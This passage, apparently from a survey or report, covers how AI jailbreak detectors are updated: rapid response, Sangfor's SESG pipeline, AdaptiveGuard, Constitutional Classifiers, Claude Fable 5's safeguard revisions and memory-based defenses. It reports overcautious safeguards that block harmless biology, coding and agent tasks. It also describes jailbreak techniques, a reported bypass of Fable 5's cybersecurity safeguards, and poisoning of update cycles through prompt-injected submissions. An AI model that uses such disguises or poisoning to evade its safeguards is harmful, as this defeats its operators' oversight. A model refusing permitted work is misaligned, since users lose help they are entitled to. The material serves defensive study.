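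Rapid response also lets the first few attacks succeed. That may be tolerable if an attacker needs many answers over several weeks to do serious damage, because the operator can intervene partway through. It is a poor safeguard when one answer is enough, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge.

Anthropic nevertheless uses rapid response against some of the most serious misuse. Its AI Safety Level 3 protections, introduced in 2025, aim to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's report on these protections lists rapid response beside real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the plan as making jailbreaks harder, detecting those that occur, and repeatedly improving the defenses. The bug bounty can supply examples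 for updates before a malicious user finds the same technique.

### A production system that retrains itself

RapidResponseBench gives the defender its examples, so it doesn't cover the work of finding them. SESG, the system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, covers the whole cycle. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security vendor, has used it since April 2026 to update a commercial detector with 1.7 billion parameters. Staff confirm each new threat and handle the cases that SESG cannot solve, while LLM agents do most of the remaining work.

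SESG looks for two kinds of failure. The first is a new jailbreak technique, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese or disguising it as a system of equations. Sangfor found automatic detection of new techniques unreliable, so its security staff collect them from customers, internal testing, research papers and forums. They describe each technique and attach at least 30 examples. The second is a request in ordinary language that falls into a category of harm the detector never learned. It is not strictly a jailbreak, because nothing is disguised, but the detector still misses it.

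Customers report most of these new categories. SESG also searches for them with a novelty score, which measures how far a conversation x lies in meaning from the data the detector trained on:

s(x) = (1 ÷ k) × Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

Here φ(x) is the conversation's embedding, and the sum runs over the k = 10 training examples x′ closest to it. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a conversation that closely matches ten training examples scores near zero. SESG scores each training example against the rest and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores.

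Even if live traffic matched the training data, about one conversation in 100 would exceed this threshold, or 10,000 a day at a volume of a million. SESG therefore groups similar high-scoring conversations and sends staff only the groups with at least 30 members. Staff decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. The threshold is recalculated from the new training data after every update, so a category stops counting as novel once the detector has learned it.

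Each round produces about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful and usually half in Chinese and half in English. For a jailbreak technique, an LLM works out rewriting rules from the collected examples. SESG then applies the rules to plain requests drawn from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones that Sangfor's staff have already labelled. Since the rules change only the form of a request, its label should still hold. The new examples also cover all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm, even if the collected ones came from only one or two. The detector learns whatever its operator defines as harmful, and Sangfor's categories, which it draws from the content rules where it operates, include political offences such as "subversion of state power".

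For a new category of harm, SESG generates examples that imitate the collected ones, varying the topic and framing within the category. The harmless examples all closely resemble the harmful ones and cover the same subject. If they were unrelated chat questions, the detector could score well by flagging anything on the topic. Another agent checks each label against the boundary staff set when they confirmed the threat, and returns faulty examples for repair.

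### Choosing what to train on and when to release

SESG trains on all the hard examples among the 4,000 and some of the easy ones. To sort them, the deployed detector first judges each example eight times. An example is hard if the detector gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG then adds at most half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label the detector handles better, and at most a quarter as many for the label it handles worse.

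The rates are uneven because a detector facing an unfamiliar threat tends to err in one direction. If it misses most harmful requests, most of the hard examples will be harmful, and training on them alone could make it flag too much. The extra easy, harmless examples counteract this and preserve what the detector already does well.

SESG then trains a new detector from the base model, using the data retained from every round so far. This takes more compute than continuing to train the deployed version, but a bad round doesn't affect later detectors once the operator discards it. Dropping 30% to 50% of each batch also keeps the growing training set manageable.

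The F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, decides what happens next:

| Result on the test sets | Action |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new training data |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat loses more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | Correct the detector with reinforcement learning, then test it again |

The reinforcement learning stage penalises misses more heavily than false alarms and gives most weight to the examples that the detector still gets wrong. Two of the six rounds described in detail needed this stage, which raised F1 from 93.5 to 98.4 in the round on role-play. If the detector fails on a threat a second time, SESG passes the threat to Sangfor's staff.

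The 5-point allowance applies to each round separately, so a detector could lose 4 points on an old threat in each of two consecutive rounds without breaking the rule. This did not happen in the six rounds. The score on classical Chinese was 96.7 after the round that introduced it and 96.2 five rounds later. Scores on six public benchmarks of general harmful content also ended close to where they began, although one fell by 4 points in the gambling round before recovering.

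### The gambling case

In the fourth round, SESG trained the detector to recognise requests for help with gambling. A typical harmful request asks which betting system is more scientific for a dice game, while a harmless look-alike asks how banks can use data analysis to detect illegal flows of money. Before the update, the detector had learned nothing about this category, and it caught 42.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. Afterwards it caught 98.9% and flagged 1.5%.

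The test set had 357 harmful and 399 harmless cases. The table shows the published rates as counts and includes the other data selection methods Sangfor's team tried.

| Training data for the new threat | New examples used | Harmful caught (of 357) | Harmless flagged (of 399) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before these rounds) | 0 | 152 | 71 | 52.4 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 321 | 35 | 90.1 |
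| Hard examples plus easy ones, with the two rates swapped | 2,980 | 345 | 32 | 94.0 |
| All generated examples | 4,000 | 346 | 8 | 97.3 |
| SESG's selection | 2,740 | 353 | 6 | 98.6 |

These totals imply that about 1,520 of the hard examples were harmful and 560 were harmless, as expected from a detector that let most gambling requests through. SESG added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones. Swapping the rates would have added 760 harmful and 140 harmless examples, and the resulting detector raised 32 false alarms instead of 6.

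The detector trained on SESG's selection caught seven more harmful cases and raised two fewer false alarms than the one trained on everything, but these differences could easily be chance. On role-play, the two scored about the same, at 98.4 and 98.5. The selection rule therefore mainly saves training data. The evidence is stronger against training on the hard cases alone, which lowered F1 by 8 or 9 points in both rounds.

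An unfamiliar technique can also cause a detector to flag harmless requests, as happened with role-play. The original detector caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. An operator who tracked only the miss rate would have seen no reason to update it. After the update, the detector caught about the same share of attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless role-play requests.

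The pre-update figures probably make the old detector look worse than it was on ordinary traffic, because Sangfor built the test sets largely from live cases the detector had got wrong, adding harmless look-alikes where there were too few. The post-update figures come from new cases of the same kind, so they show that the update worked on those cases but do not predict the false alarm rate across a whole service.

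Sangfor's team also reproduced three published attacks that SESG had not trained on. The final F1 scores were between 92 and 97. These sets contain no harmless cases, so false alarms cannot lower the scores, and F1 is higher than the share of attacks caught. Converted to catch rates, the scores rose from about 60% to 89% on a classical Chinese attack, from 70% to 94% on a role-play attack, and from 56% to 86% on a symbolic logic attack. The detector had learned something general about each technique, but it still missed about one in seven symbolic logic attacks.

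### How long an update takes

A round takes 16 to 24 hours. Staff spend about 2 hours confirming the threat and preparing the examples. Generating data takes about 5 hours, checking and selecting it about 3, and training about 6 on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Reinforcement learning adds roughly 8 hours when a round needs it. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each threat, labelling data by hand and retraining several times, and could handle at most three or four threats a month.

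Between April and June 2026, 15 threats needed an update, and SESG met the release threshold for 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training LLMs. The models that generate SESG's training data are weak in such languages and produced poor data, so the threat went to Sangfor's staff after two failed rounds. Attackers have a reason to use these languages, since a protected model's safety training may be thin there too. SESG also handles only a single request, with or without its answer, so it could not learn an attack like Crescendo that depends on several turns.

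Sangfor is reporting on its own product. Its employees helped write the paper, chose the six threats described in detail and ran the comparisons with competing detectors. They have published the nine test sets, so outsiders can check some of the results, but the company is the only source for the speed and the count of 14 out of 15. The 16 to 24 hours also leave out the time before anyone notices the threat. If a technique spreads for three weeks before staff have 30 examples, attackers will have been able to use it for three weeks and a day by the time the new detector is ready.

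Sangfor's team also repeated the six rounds with three other base models, from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. All three ended with an F1 above 95 on each of the six threats. An operator who keeps the training data from past updates can apparently switch the detector to a newer base model without rediscovering each attack.

### When the trigger never fires

An update cycle can learn only from failures that a person or program has found. *AdaptiveGuard* uses an automatic test to find them. Its detector is a small GPT-2 model trained on short prompts in plain English. For each new prompt, the system measures how far the model's internal representation of the prompt is from the average for harmless prompts and from the average for harmful ones. It treats the prompt as unfamiliar and starts an update only if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

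Retraining works well when an attack looks strange. AdaptiveGuard disguised harmful requests with ten techniques, including Base64, a Caesar cipher, translation into Zulu and several role-play templates. Its test for unfamiliar prompts flagged 95.5% of the disguised requests. Each update trained the detector on one flagged prompt and changed only a small set of added weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The detector reached its best catch rate after a median of two updates, although Base64 and Zulu took longer. When a single detector was trained on all ten techniques in turn, it caught every held-out example of each technique after training on that technique. F1 on the original plain English prompts stayed at about 85.

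These experiments include no harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. The detector learned only from attacks, and the tests of what it had learned contained only attacks. A detector that started to flag everything in Zulu would therefore have scored perfectly, even though this would be a serious failure for a service with Zulu-speaking users. The check on older data could not reveal the problem either, since those prompts were all in plain English.

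Sangfor's team tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats, and on two of them the trigger never fired, so it never updated. One was false claims about territory, such as a question about hot pot that assumes the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea. The other was dangerous safety advice, such as telling people to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. Examples of both read like ordinary sentences. AdaptiveGuard's F1 scores on these two threats stayed at 18.8 and 70.1, compared with 99.1 and 99.2 for SESG's final version.

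On the other four threats, the trigger fired for only 20% to 60% of the examples. When Sangfor's team gave AdaptiveGuard all of SESG's generated data for those threats anyway, its F1 scores rose to between 86 and 94, so it learned reasonably well once it had the data. Sangfor is a competitor, but the result follows from AdaptiveGuard's design, which makes no update for a prompt that looks familiar.

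A lower threshold would catch more ordinary-looking threats, but it would also mark more harmless prompts as unfamiliar, and someone would have to sort them. SESG's novelty score may do better on new topics because it compares meanings, but a harmful claim about a familiar topic could still score low. Reports from customers and staff remain a more dependable trigger for retraining when attacks look familiar.

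### Poisoning the update cycle

A system that learns from attacks gives attackers some influence over what it learns. An attacker who knows that the operator collects jailbreaks can submit working ones designed to damage the next version of the detector. This is data poisoning, and unlike the attack on self-labelled retraining, it works even when the operator correctly identifies the submission as a jailbreak.

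In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested the danger on the rapid response procedure. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 4 on 3,000 jailbreaks generated by Google's Gemini models and 3,000 harmless prompts. The attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not alter the harmless prompts or any labels. The weak point was the step that generates variants, in which an LLM reads the submitted text to imitate it. Text written as a prompt injection can therefore influence what the LLM produces. Each submission leads to about three training examples, so an attacker needs only 18 submissions to control up to 1% of the training set.

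At that rate, Huang and colleagues could cause either false alarms or missed harmful requests. They made detectors flag up to 100% of harmless prompts in a chosen format, such as multiple-choice questions. When they targeted school or professional subjects, the false alarm rate averaged 77.8% on the five targeted subjects and 4.7% on the others. They could also plant a hidden weakness that made the detector miss up to 96% of plainly harmful requests containing content of the attacker's choosing. The weakness also affected jailbreak strategies that the detector had just trained on, though often less strongly.

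Ordinary release checks could easily miss this damage. Huang and colleagues trained each detector until it was at least 90% accurate on held-out examples of every attack strategy, so the poisoned detectors would have looked successful. Targeted false alarms are also hard to see in an average. If 1% of a service's harmless prompts concern law and the detector wrongly flags 98% of them, the overall false alarm rate rises by only about one percentage point. To find these false alarms, operators would have to break down the rate by subject and format. Even that would not uncover a hidden weakness unless a test happened to include the attacker's chosen content.

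Huang and colleagues tried two defenses. In the first, an LLM inspected submissions before the generator saw them. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would have to send about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 through, which is an obstacle, but perhaps not a large one for someone who can automate submissions. In the second, they switched to a generator trained to resist prompt injection, and the false alarm rate on the targeted subject, law, fell from 98% to 0%. They tested this defense only against fixed, handwritten attacks, and they expect an adaptive attacker to do better. Putting poisoned examples directly into the training data also planted the hidden weakness, so a safer generator would not stop an attacker who could add examples without going through it.

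They conclude that a rapid response system cannot have fast updates, good generalisation and resistance to poisoning together. The experiments show that these goals conflict in current designs, but not that the conflict is unavoidable. For instance, the generator that resisted their attacks did not obviously make updates slower.

Sangfor requires staff to approve the evidence before any retraining round begins. The company says it keeps this step, despite the time it takes, because it makes the cycle hard to poison. Approval takes only two hours of staff time in a 16-hour round. The claim is plausible, since a person who reads 30 examples may notice strange instructions in one of them. But Sangfor's paper contains no poisoning experiment, and confirming that a submission is a genuine jailbreak doesn't rule out poisoning, because Huang and colleagues' poisoned submissions were genuine jailbreaks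 too.

Other parts of SESG may help more against poisoning. For a new technique, it extracts only rewriting rules from the collected examples and applies them to requests from its own pool, so an attacker's text is less likely to reach the training data. Its label check might also catch harmless prompts that a poisoned generator has presented as harmful. SESG is more exposed when it covers a new category of harm, because the generator then imitates the collected examples directly.

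## Changing a detector's written rules and stored examples

When an operator retrains a detector on a new attack, what the detector learns is stored in its weights, where nobody can easily read or edit it. Some defenses also keep information as text, such as a list of restricted subjects or a file of past jailbreaks, which the operator can edit directly. The operator can make these edits in three places.

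| What changes | How the defense uses it | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for generating training data | An LLM writes labelled examples that follow the rules, and the detector trains on them | Yes |
| A written policy | The detector reads the policy together with each text it classifies | No |
| A memory of past attacks | The system looks up the entries most like each new prompt and uses them in its decision | No |

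An update without retraining takes effect sooner, but it makes every request more expensive, because the system has to consult the text each time.

### Rules that generate training data

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. These jailbreaks are most dangerous when a novice needs many correct answers to finish a project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model as an illustration, though a real attacker could retry failed steps.

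Building the classifiers, or updating them, takes five steps:

1. Staff write one list of restricted content and one of permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and common medications.
2. A model without safety training writes questions that cover the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
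3. The system rewrites these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
4. An LLM reads descriptions of known techniques and invents new attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns.
5. Anthropic fine-tunes two LLMs on all of this, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

The list of permitted content is essential for keeping false alarms down. It supplies harmless look-alikes on the same subjects as the harmful examples.

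One classifier screens the user's prompt and the other screens the answer while the protected model writes it. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, and the system stops the answer when a score exceeds a threshold. To train this classifier, Sharma and colleagues minimise

λ × L + Σ BCE(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, which acts as a check on overfitting, and λ sets its weight. Because the sum runs over every token, the classifier does best if it recognises a harmful answer from its first few words. As training goes on, the highest estimate so far gradually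 replaces pₜ, since a system that has cut off an answer cannot take the decision back.

The output classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so an attacker could try to evade it by asking for the answer in a private code. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the input classifier to block prompts that set up such a code.

If a new kind of harm appears, the operator can add a rule for it to the constitution. But the constitution only describes subjects, so a new way of disguising an old subject probably requires a change in step 3 or 4, where the jailbreak techniques enter the training data. The experiments support this, since classifiers trained with more kinds of rewriting generally caught more attacks.

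### The red-team test and its costs

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safety training would give. When the graders required detail similar to that model's, no participant answered more than six questions across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed, but only because a software error released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. Many of the best reports also scored well because of weaknesses in the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it seemed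 innocent, and others obtained very long answers that earned points for their length.

On a sample of the participants' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 14% rate is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of these prompts.

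The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much to deploy it. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute, with recalibrated thresholds and a much longer list of permitted content.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
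| Model used for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Test | Human attackers | 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak found | Over 95% refused, against 14% without classifiers |
| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The strong red-team result and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. The automated attempts provide some evidence about unseen attacks, because they used techniques that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data. However, the researchers chose the thresholds to maximise the catch rate on their own jailbreak dataset, so the later version may catch a smaller share of other people's attacks.

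The later version adds 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model. If its 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate applied to each prompt, a service with 999,000 harmless prompts a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them. Chemistry questions would make up a disproportionate share of these extra refusals. Constitutional Classifiers++, a successor, also reads the protected model's internal signals.

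Sharma and colleagues switched from one constitution to another without redesigning the system, so the method carries over to new rules. But they didn't measure how quickly the classifiers recover after someone finds a new attack. Anthropic's experience with a later model gives a little evidence on that.

### Two updates to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that screen requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Anthropic model answers it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to company figures in SecurityBrief Asia.

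Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour and restored access on 1 July.

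Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no number. The 99% figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already had. In Peng and colleagues' rapid response experiments, retrained detectors did much better on strategies they had seen than on altered versions, so a modified form of the Amazon technique might well succeed more often. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

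CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in late June that the exact severity of the bypass remained contested. Anthropic reports that every less capable model it tested, including some from competitors, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

Anthropic's argument depends partly on what it calls a safety margin, meaning that it deliberately makes the classifiers flag some requests that are probably harmless. If the classifiers flagged only harmful requests, a disguise that made one look somewhat more innocent might get it through. With a wide margin, the same disguise leaves the request blocked. A weak jailbreak then unlocks only material from the margin, which is unlikely to help an attacker much. Anthropic puts the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this category and says that nobody had yet found a universal one.

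A wide margin means that fewer new techniques require an urgent update, but it inconveniences honest users every day. It is more useful when attackers can see the classifier's decisions, because an attacker who sees a fallback knows the prompt has failed and can reword it and try again. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement about a different Fable 5 safeguard that the company had initially hidden from users. Anthropic said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false alarms, whereas visible ones had to withstand probing. It still apologised for hiding the safeguard and made it visible.

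The August update went in the opposite direction. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about health and schoolwork. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution. Staff described harmless uses in more detail and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

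The update cut fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says that the classifier got better at subtle distinctions and that its boundary also moved, which would let more requests of every kind through. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update made jailbreaks easier.

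Anthropic revised the safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also gave a figure of 85% for medical and biology questions, which matches the August announcement and probably comes from it. In a document on the new model, Anthropic says it chose a wider cybersecurity margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable, but that the safeguards still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Both can be true if the classifier has become more accurate. Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most serious class.

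The remaining false alarms extend beyond questions that sound dangerous. Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with safeguards on in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and both models scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*.

### Deciding which jailbreaks to fix first

An operator who receives many reports needs a way to decide which ones justify an immediate update. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have drafted a score for cybersecurity jailbreaks based on four criteria.

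| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools already do the same thing | The jailbreak makes even experts significantly faster |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

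The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when someone finds it. SecurityBrief UK describes the draft's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that identified the flaw before its public disclosure would have given attackers a large gain. The same jailbreak would now count as no gain, because ordinary scanners can find the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less urgent as other tools improve, even if the operator does nothing.

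By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low for capability gain because weaker models could do the same work. Yet it kept Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. A shared score would be most useful in a case like this, but only if governments and other outsiders accept the developer's evidence about what weaker models can do. A company that wants to keep its product available has an interest in a low score.

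Updates also depend on people reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the program's openness but notes that it pays nothing and leaves out other subjects, such as biological weapons. The article says that most other laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Someone who finds a new way to jailbreak one of their models may have no formal way to report it.

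### Policies that the detector reads at run time

An ordinary classifier learns an approximation of a policy from thousands of labeled examples, so an operator who changes the policy has to relabel examples and retrain. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that instead take the policy as input along with the text to be classified. They reason about how the policy applies and return a decision with their reasoning. An operator who notices a new kind of harm can add a paragraph to the policy and use the updated policy on the next request.

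OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the models are based on Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its decisions under a policy matched those of human experts. When OpenAI deploys a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns which risks appear in practice. According to OpenAI, changing the policy takes less time than retraining a classifier would, but it doesn't say how much less. For comparison, a retraining round in SESG, Sangfor's production system, takes 16 to 24 hours.

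Safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches before October 2025. To reduce this, OpenAI sometimes uses a small, fast classifier to select the texts that Safety Reasoner reviews, for example in biology and self-harm. It tunes the classifier to miss as little as possible and leaves the finer judgement to Safety Reasoner. It also runs some reviews in the background while the user is already reading the answer.

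This arrangement limits what changing the policy can fix. If a new jailbreak technique gets past the small classifier, Safety Reasoner never receives the text, so a better policy makes no difference. The operator still has to retrain the small classifier.

In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a detector labeled each text under several policies at once, and a single wrong label made the whole text count as an error.

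| Model | Texts with every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These figures, from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), look worse than they are because the measure is strict. A detector that was right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would score 48%. The 14-point gap between the two 120b models shows that training improves a model's ability to apply a policy, so a general-purpose LLM with the same policy in its prompt may do noticeably worse.

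OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It would be sensible to change gpt-oss-safeguard's policy on the day someone discovers a new harm, then train a dedicated classifier if the harm persists and enough examples accumulate. The detector's reasoning may mislead an operator trying to find out why an update failed, because it sometimes contains invented material, including rules that are not in the policy.

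There is little evidence on how well policy-reading detectors catch jailbreaks. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests measure whether its safeguard models give harmful answers in a chat, a use the company advises against. They do not measure how often the models misclassify disguised requests, or whether describing a new technique in the policy prevents these errors.

One of the chat tests does point to a possible weakness. The system message tells the model not to produce a certain phrase, and the user tries to get the model to produce it anyway. The 20b safeguard model passed 51.2% of these cases, down from 63.9% for the original gpt-oss-20b. A detector that obeyed a prompt injection in the text it was classifying could return the wrong label even if its policy was good.

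### Looking up past attacks

A memory can grow much larger than a policy, because the system retrieves only a few entries at a time, while the detector has to read the full policy on every request. Three recent defenses build such a memory automatically, without changing any model's weights.

*ShieldLearner* (Ni, Wang and Wang, 2025) has an LLM study jailbreaks and keep two records of what it learns. One is a collection of attack patterns, each with a type, an explanation and an example. The other is a short list of general principles for analysing any prompt, such as considering the user's intent first. When the system misses a jailbreak, the LLM adds or changes a principle and keeps the change only if the system then catches the attack. The system also rewrites a jailbreak it has already caught until one version gets through, then learns from that version.

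Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, protect agents, which are LLMs that use tools to carry out tasks. Their system learns only from attacks that succeed:

1. Before the agent starts a task, the system retrieves stored policies related to the request and adds them to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent carries out the task or refuses it.
3. A judge, which is the same LLM in a separate call, reads the full record of what the agent did and decides whether it was harmful.
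4. If it was, an LLM writes a policy that describes the warning signs and how to respond to them.
5. The system merges this policy with a similar one, places it under a more general one, or adds it as a new entry.

This design is partly a self-check because the protected model has to apply the lessons, even though they are stored outside it. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate LLM as the detector, so it can protect a closed commercial model. It regularly searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers, and stores prompts from the datasets and summaries of the techniques in the papers. When the check on the prompt misses a jailbreak but the check on the answer catches it, the system also adds that prompt to its memory.

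| System | What it stores | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldLearner | Attack patterns and general principles | Up to five patterns that are similar enough to the prompt, and the principles |
| Self-Evolving Defense | Policies from successful attacks, arranged from general to specific | Three policies close in meaning to the request, and the more general ones above them |
| GuardrailAgent | Jailbreak prompts, summaries of techniques, and answers that jailbreaks produced | The three closest prompts, then the summaries if there is no close match; stored answers once the model has replied |

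All three compare texts by their embeddings. ShieldLearner weights similarity of meaning at 0.7 and shared keywords at 0.3, and ignores patterns that score below 0.5. Self-Evolving Defense ranks policies by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the request's. It takes at most two policies from any family, so that a large group of near-duplicates cannot fill every place.

### How much a memory helps

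Ni and colleagues first tested ShieldLearner on well-known attacks, and it stopped every one. But the system did almost as well with its memory removed, so those attacks were too easy to show whether the memory helped. They then collected 483 jailbreaks whose harmful intent was better hidden, along with 210 harmless prompts. With GPT-4o, ShieldLearner reduced the attack success rate from 84.5% to 11.8% and the false alarm rate from 18.1% to 11.6%. With the older GPT-3.5, the attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 28.2%, but the false alarm rate stayed at about 21%.

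Ni and colleagues tested the GPT-4o version with one component removed at a time. Without the general principles, the attack success rate rose to 22.4%. Without the stored patterns, it rose only to 16.8%, but the false alarm rate went from 11.6% to 27.6%. The patterns seem to have helped mainly by showing the detector what real attacks look like, so that it could leave odd but harmless prompts alone. The material from which the system learned its patterns included 300 harmless prompts. As the researchers raised the number of jailbreaks used to learn the principles from 10 to 100, the detector stopped more attacks, but its false alarm rate with GPT-3.5 rose from 20.5% to 30.5%.

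Self-Evolving Defense has better evidence on adaptive attackers. Le and colleagues tested it against AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt in response to the defended model's answers. The table compares attack success rates with no defense, with the best of four defenses that do not learn during the test, and with Self-Evolving Defense.

| Protected model | Attack | No defense | Best other defense | Self-Evolving Defense |
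|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The gain is very large on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the least resistant model. It is smaller on the other two models, and in two of the four comparisons Self-Evolving Defense beats the best alternative by less than two percentage points. An operator whose model already resists most attacks should expect a smaller gain.

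Writing general policies from past attacks helped more than only storing them. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, storing and retrieving past attacks reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning the attacks into policies reduced it to 28.1%, and merging and arranging those policies reduced it to 17.8%. A policy can cover several wordings of an attack, not just the one in a stored record.

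Continued learning also helped, though less than the initial learning did. In one test on GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues stopped adding to the memory after the first 100 harmful requests and let X-Teaming continue. Cumulative attack success was 23.4% without a defense, 13.4% with the frozen memory, and 9.4% with a memory that kept learning.

The policies can also block legitimate work. In one experiment, a library of 14 policies raised refusals of harmless agent tasks from 0% to 5.1%. Le and colleagues found that continuing to learn from harmless tasks made the problem slightly worse. Some legitimate tasks involve steps that look harmful in isolation, so the judge marks them as attacks and the system writes policies against them. Because the system retrieves policies by similarity, these policies then block other users doing the same kind of work.

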